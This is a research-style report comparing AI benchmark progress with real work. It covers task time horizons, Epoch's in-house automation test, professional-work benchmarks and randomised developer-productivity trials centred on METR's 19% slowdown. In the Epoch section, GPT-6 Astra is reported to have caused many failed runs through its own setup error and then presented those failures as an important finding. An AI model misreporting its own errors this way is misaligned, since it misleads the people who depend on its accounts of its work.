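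Games provide a more recent check on some of the properties. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game, players have limited health, cannot undo a bad decision and never see the same run twice. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that over six months in 2026, the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The models also did reasonably well at a sequel released this year, although they have much less information about it. At the hardest setting, top human players still win an estimated 85% of runs, compared with 20% for the best model. But models have evidently progressed quickly despite irreversible mistakes and scarce resources when the goal is clear and a program can check who won. If messiness does slow progress, unclear goals and the lack of a reliable check are more likely causes. METR's November 2026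 update is consistent with this, since models did worse on its open-ended tasks.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

To see how much context matters, METR took five recent issues from one of its own repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. Maintainers fixed them during their normal work. Skilled outside contractors who were new to the code then attempted four of the six.

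| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Maintainers scored each solution as they would a pull request. A score of 1 meant they could merge it as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial faults, 0.25 meant it needed small changes first, and 0 meant it needed fundamental rework. The contractor on Issue 8 therefore took more than five times as long and still did not quite finish.

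Three models attempted the same issues, so we can check whose time better predicts the models' results. The predictions below use the time-horizon curve with β = 1 and average over the four timed tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from contractors' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 79% | 25% | 36% |
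| o1 | 39 min | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The contractors' times come much closer. Four tasks are too few to be conclusive, and a score with partial credit isn't quite a success rate, but Kwa and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the full set. They suggest that time horizons correspond better to the work of people with little context than to the work of people with a lot of it.

METR also measures the length of its benchmark tasks by how long newcomers take, so a horizon of one hour means one hour of a newcomer's time. This makes little difference on the benchmark tasks, because METR designed them to need little context, but on an issue from a working codebase, a newcomer spends most of the hour learning what a maintainer already knows. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, o1's horizon of 39 minutes is only two to eight minutes of a maintainer's time.

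Savings are also harder to achieve on tasks that take a maintainer only five minutes. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to review a model's attempt, and less for the easier issues. That is a small addition to a task that would take a contractor 81 minutes, but it could use up most of the possible gain for a maintainer, even before counting the time spent writing instructions and fixing mistakes. The same model could therefore help a newcomer a great deal and be nearly useless to a developer who knows the repository well.

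### A fixed ratio or a fixed cost

Whether context causes a lasting gap depends on how the gap changes as tasks get longer. If outsiders always take 5 to 18 times as long as experts working on familiar code, the gap is constant and amounts to a delay of 8 to 15 months at the current pace. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours would then correspond to two to eight hours of work by such an expert.

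The ratio may vary with the length of the task, though. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These gaps are fairly similar, even though one issue took the maintainer four times as long as the others. We would expect this if getting to know the code takes about 80 minutes regardless of the task. An outsider would then need 17 times as long as an insider for a five-minute repair, but only 17% longer for an eight-hour project.

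Some timings from SWE-bench Verified fit the same pattern. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the project. Kwa and colleagues had outsiders try four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours. Being new to the project seems to have slowed the outsiders a lot on short tasks but only a little on longer ones.

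If missing context adds a fixed amount of time to outsiders' work, horizons measured in experts' time start far below horizons measured in outsiders' time and then catch up. The paper also has slight evidence of this. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon 7.8 times longer on METR's tasks, where outsiders set the times, than on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, the most capable model in that comparison, the horizon was slightly shorter on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the way the tasks were timed explains the steeper trend on SWE-bench Verified. Missing context would then have caused a large gap in early 2025 and would explain less and less of it as models took on longer work, which is the opposite of a trend gap.

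This evidence comes from ten tasks and a small repository. In a large company, the time spent learning may grow with the size of the job, because a week-long project requires knowledge of customers, past decisions and other teams that a five-minute repair does not. Kwa and colleagues note that new engineers often need weeks before they contribute much.

Models also struggle with different things than human newcomers do. The contractors had to look up tools and ideas, asking, for instance, "what is DVC?" (a data management program). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. Contractors' times may predict models' success even though the tasks are hard for different reasons. If so, a better search tool or a larger working memory could help models much more than it would help a new employee.

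### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has since tried to keep context roughly constant. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October 2026 round of its test, six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's ordinary work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no help from people.

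In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded AI models' work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the rubric items. The models were better at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples, whereas a staff designer had drawn a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low text limit for the models it was studying that 22% of runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

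More documents might not have prevented that second mistake. A new employee could have made it, but a good one would have wondered why so many answers were missing. Hong found similar weaknesses in the November round. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits their ability to review their own work. The best result was in data-centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

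Two rounds also give a first look at the trend. The table shows the scores alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The October index scores come from Mantell and Stewart, and the score of 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same as Fable 5.2 on the index.

| Model | Round | Index | Rubric items met |
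|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

OpenAI's newer model gained about five points on the index and nothing on Epoch's work, which is consistent with a trend gap. Anthropic's newer model gained eight points on the index and 17 on Epoch's work. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, neither change means much by itself. The difference between the two November models is more informative, because it shows that models with almost the same benchmark scores can perform very differently on a particular organisation's work.

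Hong and colleagues stress that a task with 65% of its items right is still a failed task, since someone has to find and fix the rest. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability *q*. It meets all ten with probability q^10, which is about 1% when *q* is 65%, 14% at 82% and 60% at 95%. Real requirements aren't independent, and models fail the hard ones repeatedly. Still, a model can improve steadily for a long time while the number of tasks it finishes barely changes, and then that number can rise quickly. A very low pass rate on a strict test is therefore weak evidence that progress is slow.

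### Other tests built from professional work

The strict tests of 2026 have very low pass rates. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led the field on a collection of 91 knowledge-work tasks but fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

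In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, for example, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly answered that both dates qualify, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. A competent adviser would have told her without being asked. According to Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents*, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts when a pass requires 95% of the rubric.

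Agents' Last Exam, which a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, published in July 2026, is much broader, with more than 1,500 tasks from experts in 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that the models scored below 25%, and that every agent tested, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier. Scores on benchmarks of self-contained tasks are far higher, so these results are good evidence of a level gap, but they can't show a trend gap because they cover a single point in time. The hardest tier is especially uninformative about the rate of progress, because a model close to mastering those tasks gets the same zero as one that is nowhere close.

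AI agents have improved on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they find its work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. About eight months later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Fable 5.

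This rise multiplies the odds of success by 7.3. If all the projects were of similar length and β were 1, the time horizon on them would have doubled about every 2.8 months, slightly faster than the 3.6 months reported for METR's horizons. The model accounts for only part of the rise, because the newer agents also had a better scaffold. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contained more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. But Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% in the same round of results, so the model clearly mattered too. On this evidence, agents started from a very low level on messy work, but their progress on it is not obviously slower.

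### Occasional and reliable success

A model can also occasionally fail at work on a task it usually gets right. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by raising the required success rate from 50% to 80%. Up to early 2025, the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew almost exactly as fast, doubling every 213 days compared with every 212.

The gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons may have widened since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was about ten. But this compares only two models, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain.

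Much real work needs a success rate well above 80%. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring time horizons at 95% or 98% success would require very large sets of tasks with almost no scoring errors. Becker suspects that people can stop checking carefully at around these success rates, so time horizons are hardest to measure where they would be most useful for estimating time saved.

### The objection that a messier benchmark is still a benchmark

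The tests built from real work can all be criticized for still being benchmarks, however messy their tasks are. Once researchers have set the tasks and written the rubrics, AI companies can train on similar material, and scores may again rise faster than usefulness.

This seems to have happened to GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation and training data, has added tasks that it keeps private, and the five leading models score between 13 and 27 percentage points lower on its version. Harder tasks could explain the lower scores, but not why the ranking changes. Fable 5 ranks last of the five on the public tasks and first on Mercor's. Some of the others have probably become better at the public tasks than at the work those tasks represent.

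Realistic tests also rank models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, and they criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing occupations by their share of the economy or from an official list. Real work varies, so a model's score depends on whose work the researchers chose.

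The objection is much weaker against comparisons within a test. Kwa and colleagues used the same models, scaffolds and scoring for their tidier and messier tasks, so the difference between the two halves is informative even if neither resembles office work. Comparing maintainers' and contractors' times on the same issue is informative in the same way.

Testers can also build a test from tasks they need done. If they act on the results in their own work, they have a reason to notice when a high score is worthless. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, Anson Ho proposed that people pick tasks they do regularly, judge a model's attempts themselves and repeat the exercise as models improve. AI failed all of Ho's tasks. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on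 the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

However, if Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks get harder with each round, and average scores could stay flat while AI automates more of the organisation's work. Anyone reading the scores as a trend would then see a growing gap between benchmarks and real work, but the test's design would have caused it. Epoch could avoid this by keeping the retired tasks in the average or by publishing the share of all tasks that AI has taken over.

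## A randomised trial that found developers slowed down

Graded code and task analyses show how well models work alone, while productivity trials test whether the models save people time. Randomised trials assign access to AI at random, so a large difference between work done with and without it is unlikely to come from differences in the developers or tasks. METR's early-2025 trial is the best known because it found that AI slowed developers down, after most earlier trials had found gains.

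### Earlier trials that found gains

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of GitHub Copilot just before its public release in 2022. Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed. The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them.

Every participant had to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right text, not handle real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve tests that would grade their code, and the clock stopped when a submission first passed all of them. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

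Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval 21% to 89% less). These averages leave out the quarter of participants who never finished.

This trial was much like a coding benchmark with a person added. The task was self-contained and required no knowledge of an existing codebase, and a program checked whether the work was done. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality. In the simple model from the first section, the change in completion time is *c* − *p*, where *c* is the time spent instructing and checking and *p* is the chance of success. Visible tests keep *c* small because anyone can check a suggestion by running them.

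*How much does AI impact development speed* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google that also timed developers on a task set by the researchers. AI reduced completion time by about 21%.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random selection of developers in 2022 or 2023, and let the others have it later. Because the developers had no common task to time, the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

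Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on the people who started using Copilot because of the invitation. For example, if an invitation raised average output by 10% and the share of users by 40 percentage points, they would estimate a 25% gain for each new user. This method magnifies random noise along with the effect.

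| Trial | Change in weekly pull requests among users | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | 43 |
| Combined | +26% | 10 |

The 95% interval for the combined figure runs from about 6% to 46%. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%. At Microsoft, junior developers and recent hires seemed to gain the most.

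If pull requests stayed the same size and people worked the same hours, completing 26% more of them would mean spending 21% less time on each (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79). But developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's norms keep the size fairly stable. Commits, the smaller changes that make up a pull request, rose by only 14%, but that estimate is too uncertain to show whether pull requests got smaller.

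### How METR's trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, wanted to study real work with a measure that splitting up tasks could not inflate. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

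Each developer first listed issues that they wanted to work on, preferably ones that would take no more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each issue, usually by a simulated coin toss, to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they chose, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

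This design has several advantages. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill mattered less than they would in a comparison of two groups. Each job was listed before it was randomly assigned to a condition, so nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one job into several. The code also went through the project's normal review, and the recorded time included making any changes that reviewers asked for.

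Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that allowing AI halves the time, and +100% would mean that it doubles it.

By chance, the AI-allowed issues were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

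log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

Here *T* is the time an issue took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the forecast without AI, and ε is random variation. The effect is S = e^β − 1.

### A slowdown of 19%

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI increased completion time by 19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%; METR, 2026). Comparing the two average times directly gives a larger slowdown of 34%, mostly because the AI-allowed issues were harder. Adjusting for forecast difficulty reduces the slowdown to about 22% (1.34 ÷ (116/106)).

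The researchers repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether a flaw in the trial had produced the result.

| Analysis | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Without 25 early issues that METR randomised differently | +20% |
| Only developers who left none of their assigned issues unfinished by accident | +21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
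| Length of screen recordings instead of reported time | +25% |
| Two extreme assumptions about issues still awaiting review | +14% and +23% |

The slowdown appears in all of these checks, but they all rely on the same 16 developers. The main confidence interval mostly reflects the random assignment of issues, and another group of developers might have had a different result. When Becker and colleagues also allowed for variation between developers, one method gave a somewhat wider interval. The main interval starts at +2%, so widening it slightly could make it include zero. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large speedup for these developers than it is for a slowdown of any particular size. Results also varied between developers, and about a quarter seem to have been faster with AI.

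### What people expected and what they believed afterwards

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. By that estimate, an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI should have taken about 80 with it, but the measured effect implies 119. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists forecast a 39% reduction and the 54 machine-learning experts forecast 38%, although they had read a detailed description of the trial and METR had offered to pay them for accuracy.

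The developers predicted reasonably well how long an issue would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of which issues suited AI. AI did not slow them down on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. However, they were far too optimistic about the time AI would save on all of the issues.

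Participants in the web-server trial made the opposite mistake, guessing that Copilot had increased their productivity by 35% when it had more than halved the time they took. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average guess as those who had used it for an hour. This suggests that people were reporting a general impression of such tools. METR's developers also barely changed their minds, even after weeks of use.

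The two trials found effects in opposite directions, but a survey of the participants would have found a sizeable time saving in both. It is also more certain that METR's developers misjudged the effect than that they slowed down. Even if the true effect were a 2% slowdown, the bottom of the interval, their belief afterwards would still be wrong by 22 percentage points.

The same pattern appears in the wider literature. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023. Reported effects were mostly positive, but more so when researchers asked for opinions than when they took objective measurements. The studies used 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, typically five per study, so studies that seem to disagree may have measured different things.

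Developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. Some said working with AI felt easier, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. They may have valued the ease or still believed that Cursor saved them time.

### Where the time went

Most developers recorded their screens as they worked. The researchers labelled 143 hours of these recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They then removed recordings that were faulty, showed cheating or did not match the reported time, which left 84 hours covering 74 issues.

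When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output, and they were idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, which together come to about 15 minutes on an issue that takes 119 minutes with AI.

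That is less than the 19 minutes that AI added, and AI also saved some time on coding. Prompting and idleness must account for some of the difference, and some of the added time may have been counted in other categories. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted every change and wrote the solution by hand. Some of that hour would probably count as testing or reading code, even though the failed attempt caused it.

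The recordings also suggest that developers rarely gave AI a whole issue and then repaired the result. Given METR's estimates of repair time, working that way would produce a 19% slowdown only if instructing, waiting and reviewing took more than half of the total time, and the measured shares for waiting and reviewing are much smaller than that. Most developers apparently used AI for parts of an issue and still did much of the work themselves.

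In 16% of the AI-allowed recordings, the developer never prompted a model. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI, which may differ from the effect of using it. If access made no difference on issues where developers didn't use AI, the slowdown on the remaining issues would be about 23%, larger than the one the trial measured. The recordings may not represent the whole trial, because the researchers labelled shorter ones first and developers often didn't record small changes after a review.

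### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown. They checked each against the recordings, surveys, interviews and subgroup results. They found evidence that five contributed, unclear evidence for ten and evidence that six did not contribute.

The researchers warn readers not to rely on any single piece of this evidence, because the trial was too small for reliable subgroup comparisons. Even with all 246 issues, it could barely distinguish a 19% slowdown from zero. If the issues were split into two equal halves, the difference between the halves would have twice the standard error of the main estimate. To be statistically significant, the slowdown would have to be about 2% in one half and 39% in the other. Anyone who makes twenty such comparisons should expect one to be significant by chance.

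Some subgroup results vary a lot. The slowdown was 42% among developers who finished all of their AI-disallowed issues, but 21% among those who finished all of their AI-allowed issues. Noise is the only obvious explanation for such a large difference.

#### The five factors with support

Of the five factors, familiarity with the project has the best evidence, because it is the only one the paper examines by comparing issues within the trial. For the second half of the issues, developers rated their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer, who was new to a Git feature called hooks, thought an issue involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". This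 supports the idea that benchmarks compare models with newcomers, whereas the developers in the trial were experts.

Developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. They reported that models edited the wrong part of the project, or lacked the information that an odd-looking line was there to keep old data working. One developer compared AI to a new contributor, who would make similar mistakes. The researchers did not directly measure this implicit context, so the evidence consists of what developers said.

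The evidence for a third factor, project size, is also indirect. Developers said that models made unwanted changes in distant parts of the code and failed to edit large files. The projects were much bigger and older than those in the laboratory trials. But the paper does not show that AI slowed developers more in the trial's larger projects, and the largest projects may also have the most unwritten rules.

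There is more quantitative evidence for low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes. In the simple model, *p* was low and *c* was high. Developers had to spend time checking each suggestion before they knew whether it was any good.

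Over-optimism explains why the developers kept using AI, but something else must have made it slow them down. They were free to ignore AI, so if they had known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the average slowdown should in principle have been close to zero. This implies that better feedback could remove much of such a loss even if the models never improved.

#### The factors with unclear or no support

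Of the ten unclear factors, the amount of work done matters most for interpreting the result. If developers built more elaborate solutions when they had AI, they might have produced more value in the extra time. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time on AI-allowed issues, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily more useful. Developers who said that AI had expanded their issues were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what would be expected if extra work explained the slowdown.

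Poor first drafts could also have taken longer to fix after review. Developers spent 15 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI, compared with 9 minutes when they couldn't. The six-minute difference is not statistically significant either. Issues averaged two hours, so six minutes is about 5% of the total and could account for only a small part of the slowdown.

Developers picked small, well-defined issues or broke larger ones up, and they left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Clear instructions help both models and experts, so this choice of issues might have affected the result in either direction. The issues were also probably tidier than the developers' normal work, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of messiness.

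How people behaved in the trial may also have affected the result. Some developers said they used AI more than was sensible because they were in a study. Developers could choose the order of their issues and may have left the AI-allowed ones for when they were tired, though none reported doing so. People who depended heavily on AI may have declined to take part. The remaining factors with unclear effects are the speed of the models, the developers' skill with the tools and how well the tools used the models' abilities.

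The six factors with evidence against them are mostly faults a sceptical reader would look for first. They include the choice of statistical model, the reliability of reported times, unfinished issues and an unfamiliar editor. The researchers could check all four by repeating the analysis. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings of AI-disallowed work. The developers also used up-to-date models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best available at the time, appeared in 59% of the AI-allowed recordings.

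### What the trial can show about benchmarks

Becker and colleagues describe the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than common benchmarks suggest. The strength of that evidence depends on what benchmark results predicted for the trial's issues. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks would take a newcomer, while the trial's issues took experts about two hours each.

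METR's four issues with both timings suggest that a newcomer needs roughly 80 extra minutes to get to know the code. A two-hour issue would then take a newcomer 200 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes and a β of about 1 on the time-horizon curve (a different β from the one in the trial's equation), so its predicted success rate is

1 / (1 + 200/59) ≈ 23%

At that rate, the simple model predicts that developers lose time whenever instructing and checking the AI takes more than 23% of the original time, and that they are 19% slower when it takes 42%. This estimate is rough, because the 80 minutes comes from a small repository and developers could give the AI just the parts of an issue that suited it. Still, it shows that the time horizon and the slowdown are compatible. Many people expected a large speedup because they treated an hour of a newcomer's work as an hour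 of an expert's.

The trial cannot show whether benchmarks overstate the rate of progress, because it tested one generation of tools, mostly on issues started in February and March 2025. To find out whether productivity is rising more slowly than benchmark scores, researchers would have to repeat the trial with successive models and comparable developers and tasks. METR's follow-up in late 2025 suggested a speedup, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The best models' time horizon has grown nearly fiftyfold since the original trial, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

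Becker and colleagues also warn against several conclusions. The trial doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, since few people work on a large project that they have known for years. Its results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial also didn't test work other than software development. The researchers expected that more reliable models or better ways of using them could speed up even the same developers.

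### Whether task complexity explains the difference

Completion time fell by 56% in the web-server trial and rose by 19% in METR's. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes it to task complexity. In this explanation, AI does well on constrained, clearly defined tasks but can slow work on real projects that require a lot of context.

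Complexity is a plausible cause, but the trials also differed in nearly every other respect.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 | 2022–2023 | Early 2025 |
| Main tool | Copilot's code suggestions | Copilot's code suggestions | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Developers | Freelancers starting from a template | Company employees | Long-standing contributors |
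| Task | One toy web server | Normal work | Issues listed in advance |
| Standard | Twelve visible tests | Company's own review | Project's own review |
| Outcome | Time taken | Pull requests per week | Time taken |
| Pay | More for finishing sooner | Normal employment | Hourly rate |
| Randomised by | Person | Person or team | Issue |

Complexity alone does not easily explain the company trials. Microsoft employees also work on complex software, yet their output appeared to rise. This evidence is not decisive, because developers can submit more pull requests without saving time, and the gains seemed largest among junior staff. But it suggests that experience or the choice of outcome matters too. METR's data also suggest this, since the slowdown was greater on familiar tasks even after the researchers adjusted for how long each issue was likely to take.

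Complexity can also mean several things, including the difficulty of the problem itself, as in a cryptography puzzle that needs no knowledge of a particular project, and the amount of background required, as in a one-line repair that may depend on ten years of past decisions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, argues that the decisive property is whether someone can easily check the result. The web server is almost ideal in this respect. Becker and colleagues add that models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training, which would help them on the web server task even if it were complicated.

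Lobentanzer's second argument is that laboratory trials measure what a tool can do when little context is needed, while field trials measure the benefit that remains after people have checked the output and fitted it into their project. This is more convincing than the first argument, and it weakens the case for using laboratory trials to confirm benchmark results. Benchmarks and laboratory trials both leave out much of the checking and integration, so they could agree and still be a poor guide to normal work.

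*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) offers a broader explanation. It reviews the literature and concludes that whether AI speeds developers up or slows them down, and by how much, depends on their expertise, the novelty of the task and the maturity of the codebase. These properties usually occur together, since experts tend to do familiar work in mature projects. *Vibe Coding* notes that the trials also tested different models. METR's trial used newer models and had the worse result, but that doesn't mean better models slow people down.

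A trial could separate complexity from familiarity by giving newcomers and long-standing contributors the same short and long issues and the same tools. If complexity is the main cause, AI should save both groups a smaller share of their time on the more complex issues. If familiarity is the main cause, newcomers should save time even on issues where AI slows long-standing contributors down.

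## Learning curves and immature tools

Only 44% of the developers in METR's early-2025 trial had used Cursor before. The slowdown might reflect users' inexperience or the editor's shortcomings more than the models' limits. In either case, models can already do more than people get out of them. If inexperience is the problem, people should save more time with the same model as they practice. If the tools are the problem, a better scaffold should have the same effect.

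### Practice in the early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues report that 93% of the developers had already used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that most had spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models. METR also trained them to use Cursor and checked that they could prompt it, accept its changes and undo them. It gave them feedback during the trial.

AI slowed developers with prior Cursor experience about as much as it slowed those without it. Experience with GitHub Copilot or chatbots made no visible difference either. The slowdown stayed about the same when the researchers excluded as many as the first eight AI-allowed issues from each developer. When they grouped issues by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor, they found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours.

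These checks are weaker than they look. The developers completed an average of 8.5 AI-allowed issues each, so leaving out the first eight removes most of the data. At about two hours per issue, the average developer gained only 17 hours of practice during the trial. The comparison by earlier experience is as imprecise as the trial's other subgroup comparisons. If two groups of equal size showed no difference, the true effect of experience could still be anything from a 27% cut in completion time to a 36% increase. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that a few days of practice would have turned the slowdown into a large gain.

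### The disputed evidence on heavy users

The paper's graph shows AI cutting completion time by about 25% on issues where the developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. But only one developer seemed to have that much experience when the paper came out. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* identifies him as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student, and puts his speedup at 38%, which is higher than the graph's figure.

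Simon Willison, a software engineer who writes about AI tools, thought the trial mainly showed a steep learning curve. In this view, developers slow down when they first fit AI into their work and speed up only once they learn to use it well. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* distinguishes operating a tool from being fluent with it. A short training session can teach someone how to prompt Cursor, but probably not how to give it the right context or notice early that its output is going wrong.

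The gain among heavy users disappeared after a correction. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI slowed this developer down. Becker and colleagues kept the original graph but noted in a footnote that including the second developer brings the estimate for heavy users to roughly zero. Opposite results from two people provide almost no evidence about heavy users in general.

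Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience of their tools. Inexperience alone therefore can't explain why METR's result was different. The web-server trial supports this, since participants used Copilot before its public release and still finished much faster. However, accepting short code suggestions may take less skill than directing an agent. Rush also noted that expert forecasters knew how experienced the developers were and still expected a large speedup. A steep learning curve would therefore have surprised the experts, but they could have been wrong. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to develop, a possibility the trial could not test.

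Practice can also distort the comparison, because developers who rely on AI may get slower without it. Suppose an issue takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without. If the unaided time later rises to 125 minutes, AI appears to cut completion time by 5%, even though nobody has become faster with it. A study of learning should therefore track completion times with AI as well as how they compare with unaided times.

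Anthony attributes his own result mostly to his work habits, not to mastery of Cursor. He gives AI only the work it handles reliably, such as writing tests or explaining unfamiliar code, and writes low-level code for graphics processors himself. He limits the time he spends on each attempt, because he could easily keep going when the model seems close to a solution, and he does other small tasks while he waits. Other developers could copy most of these habits quickly, but learning what a model handles reliably takes longer, and they may have to learn it again with each new model.
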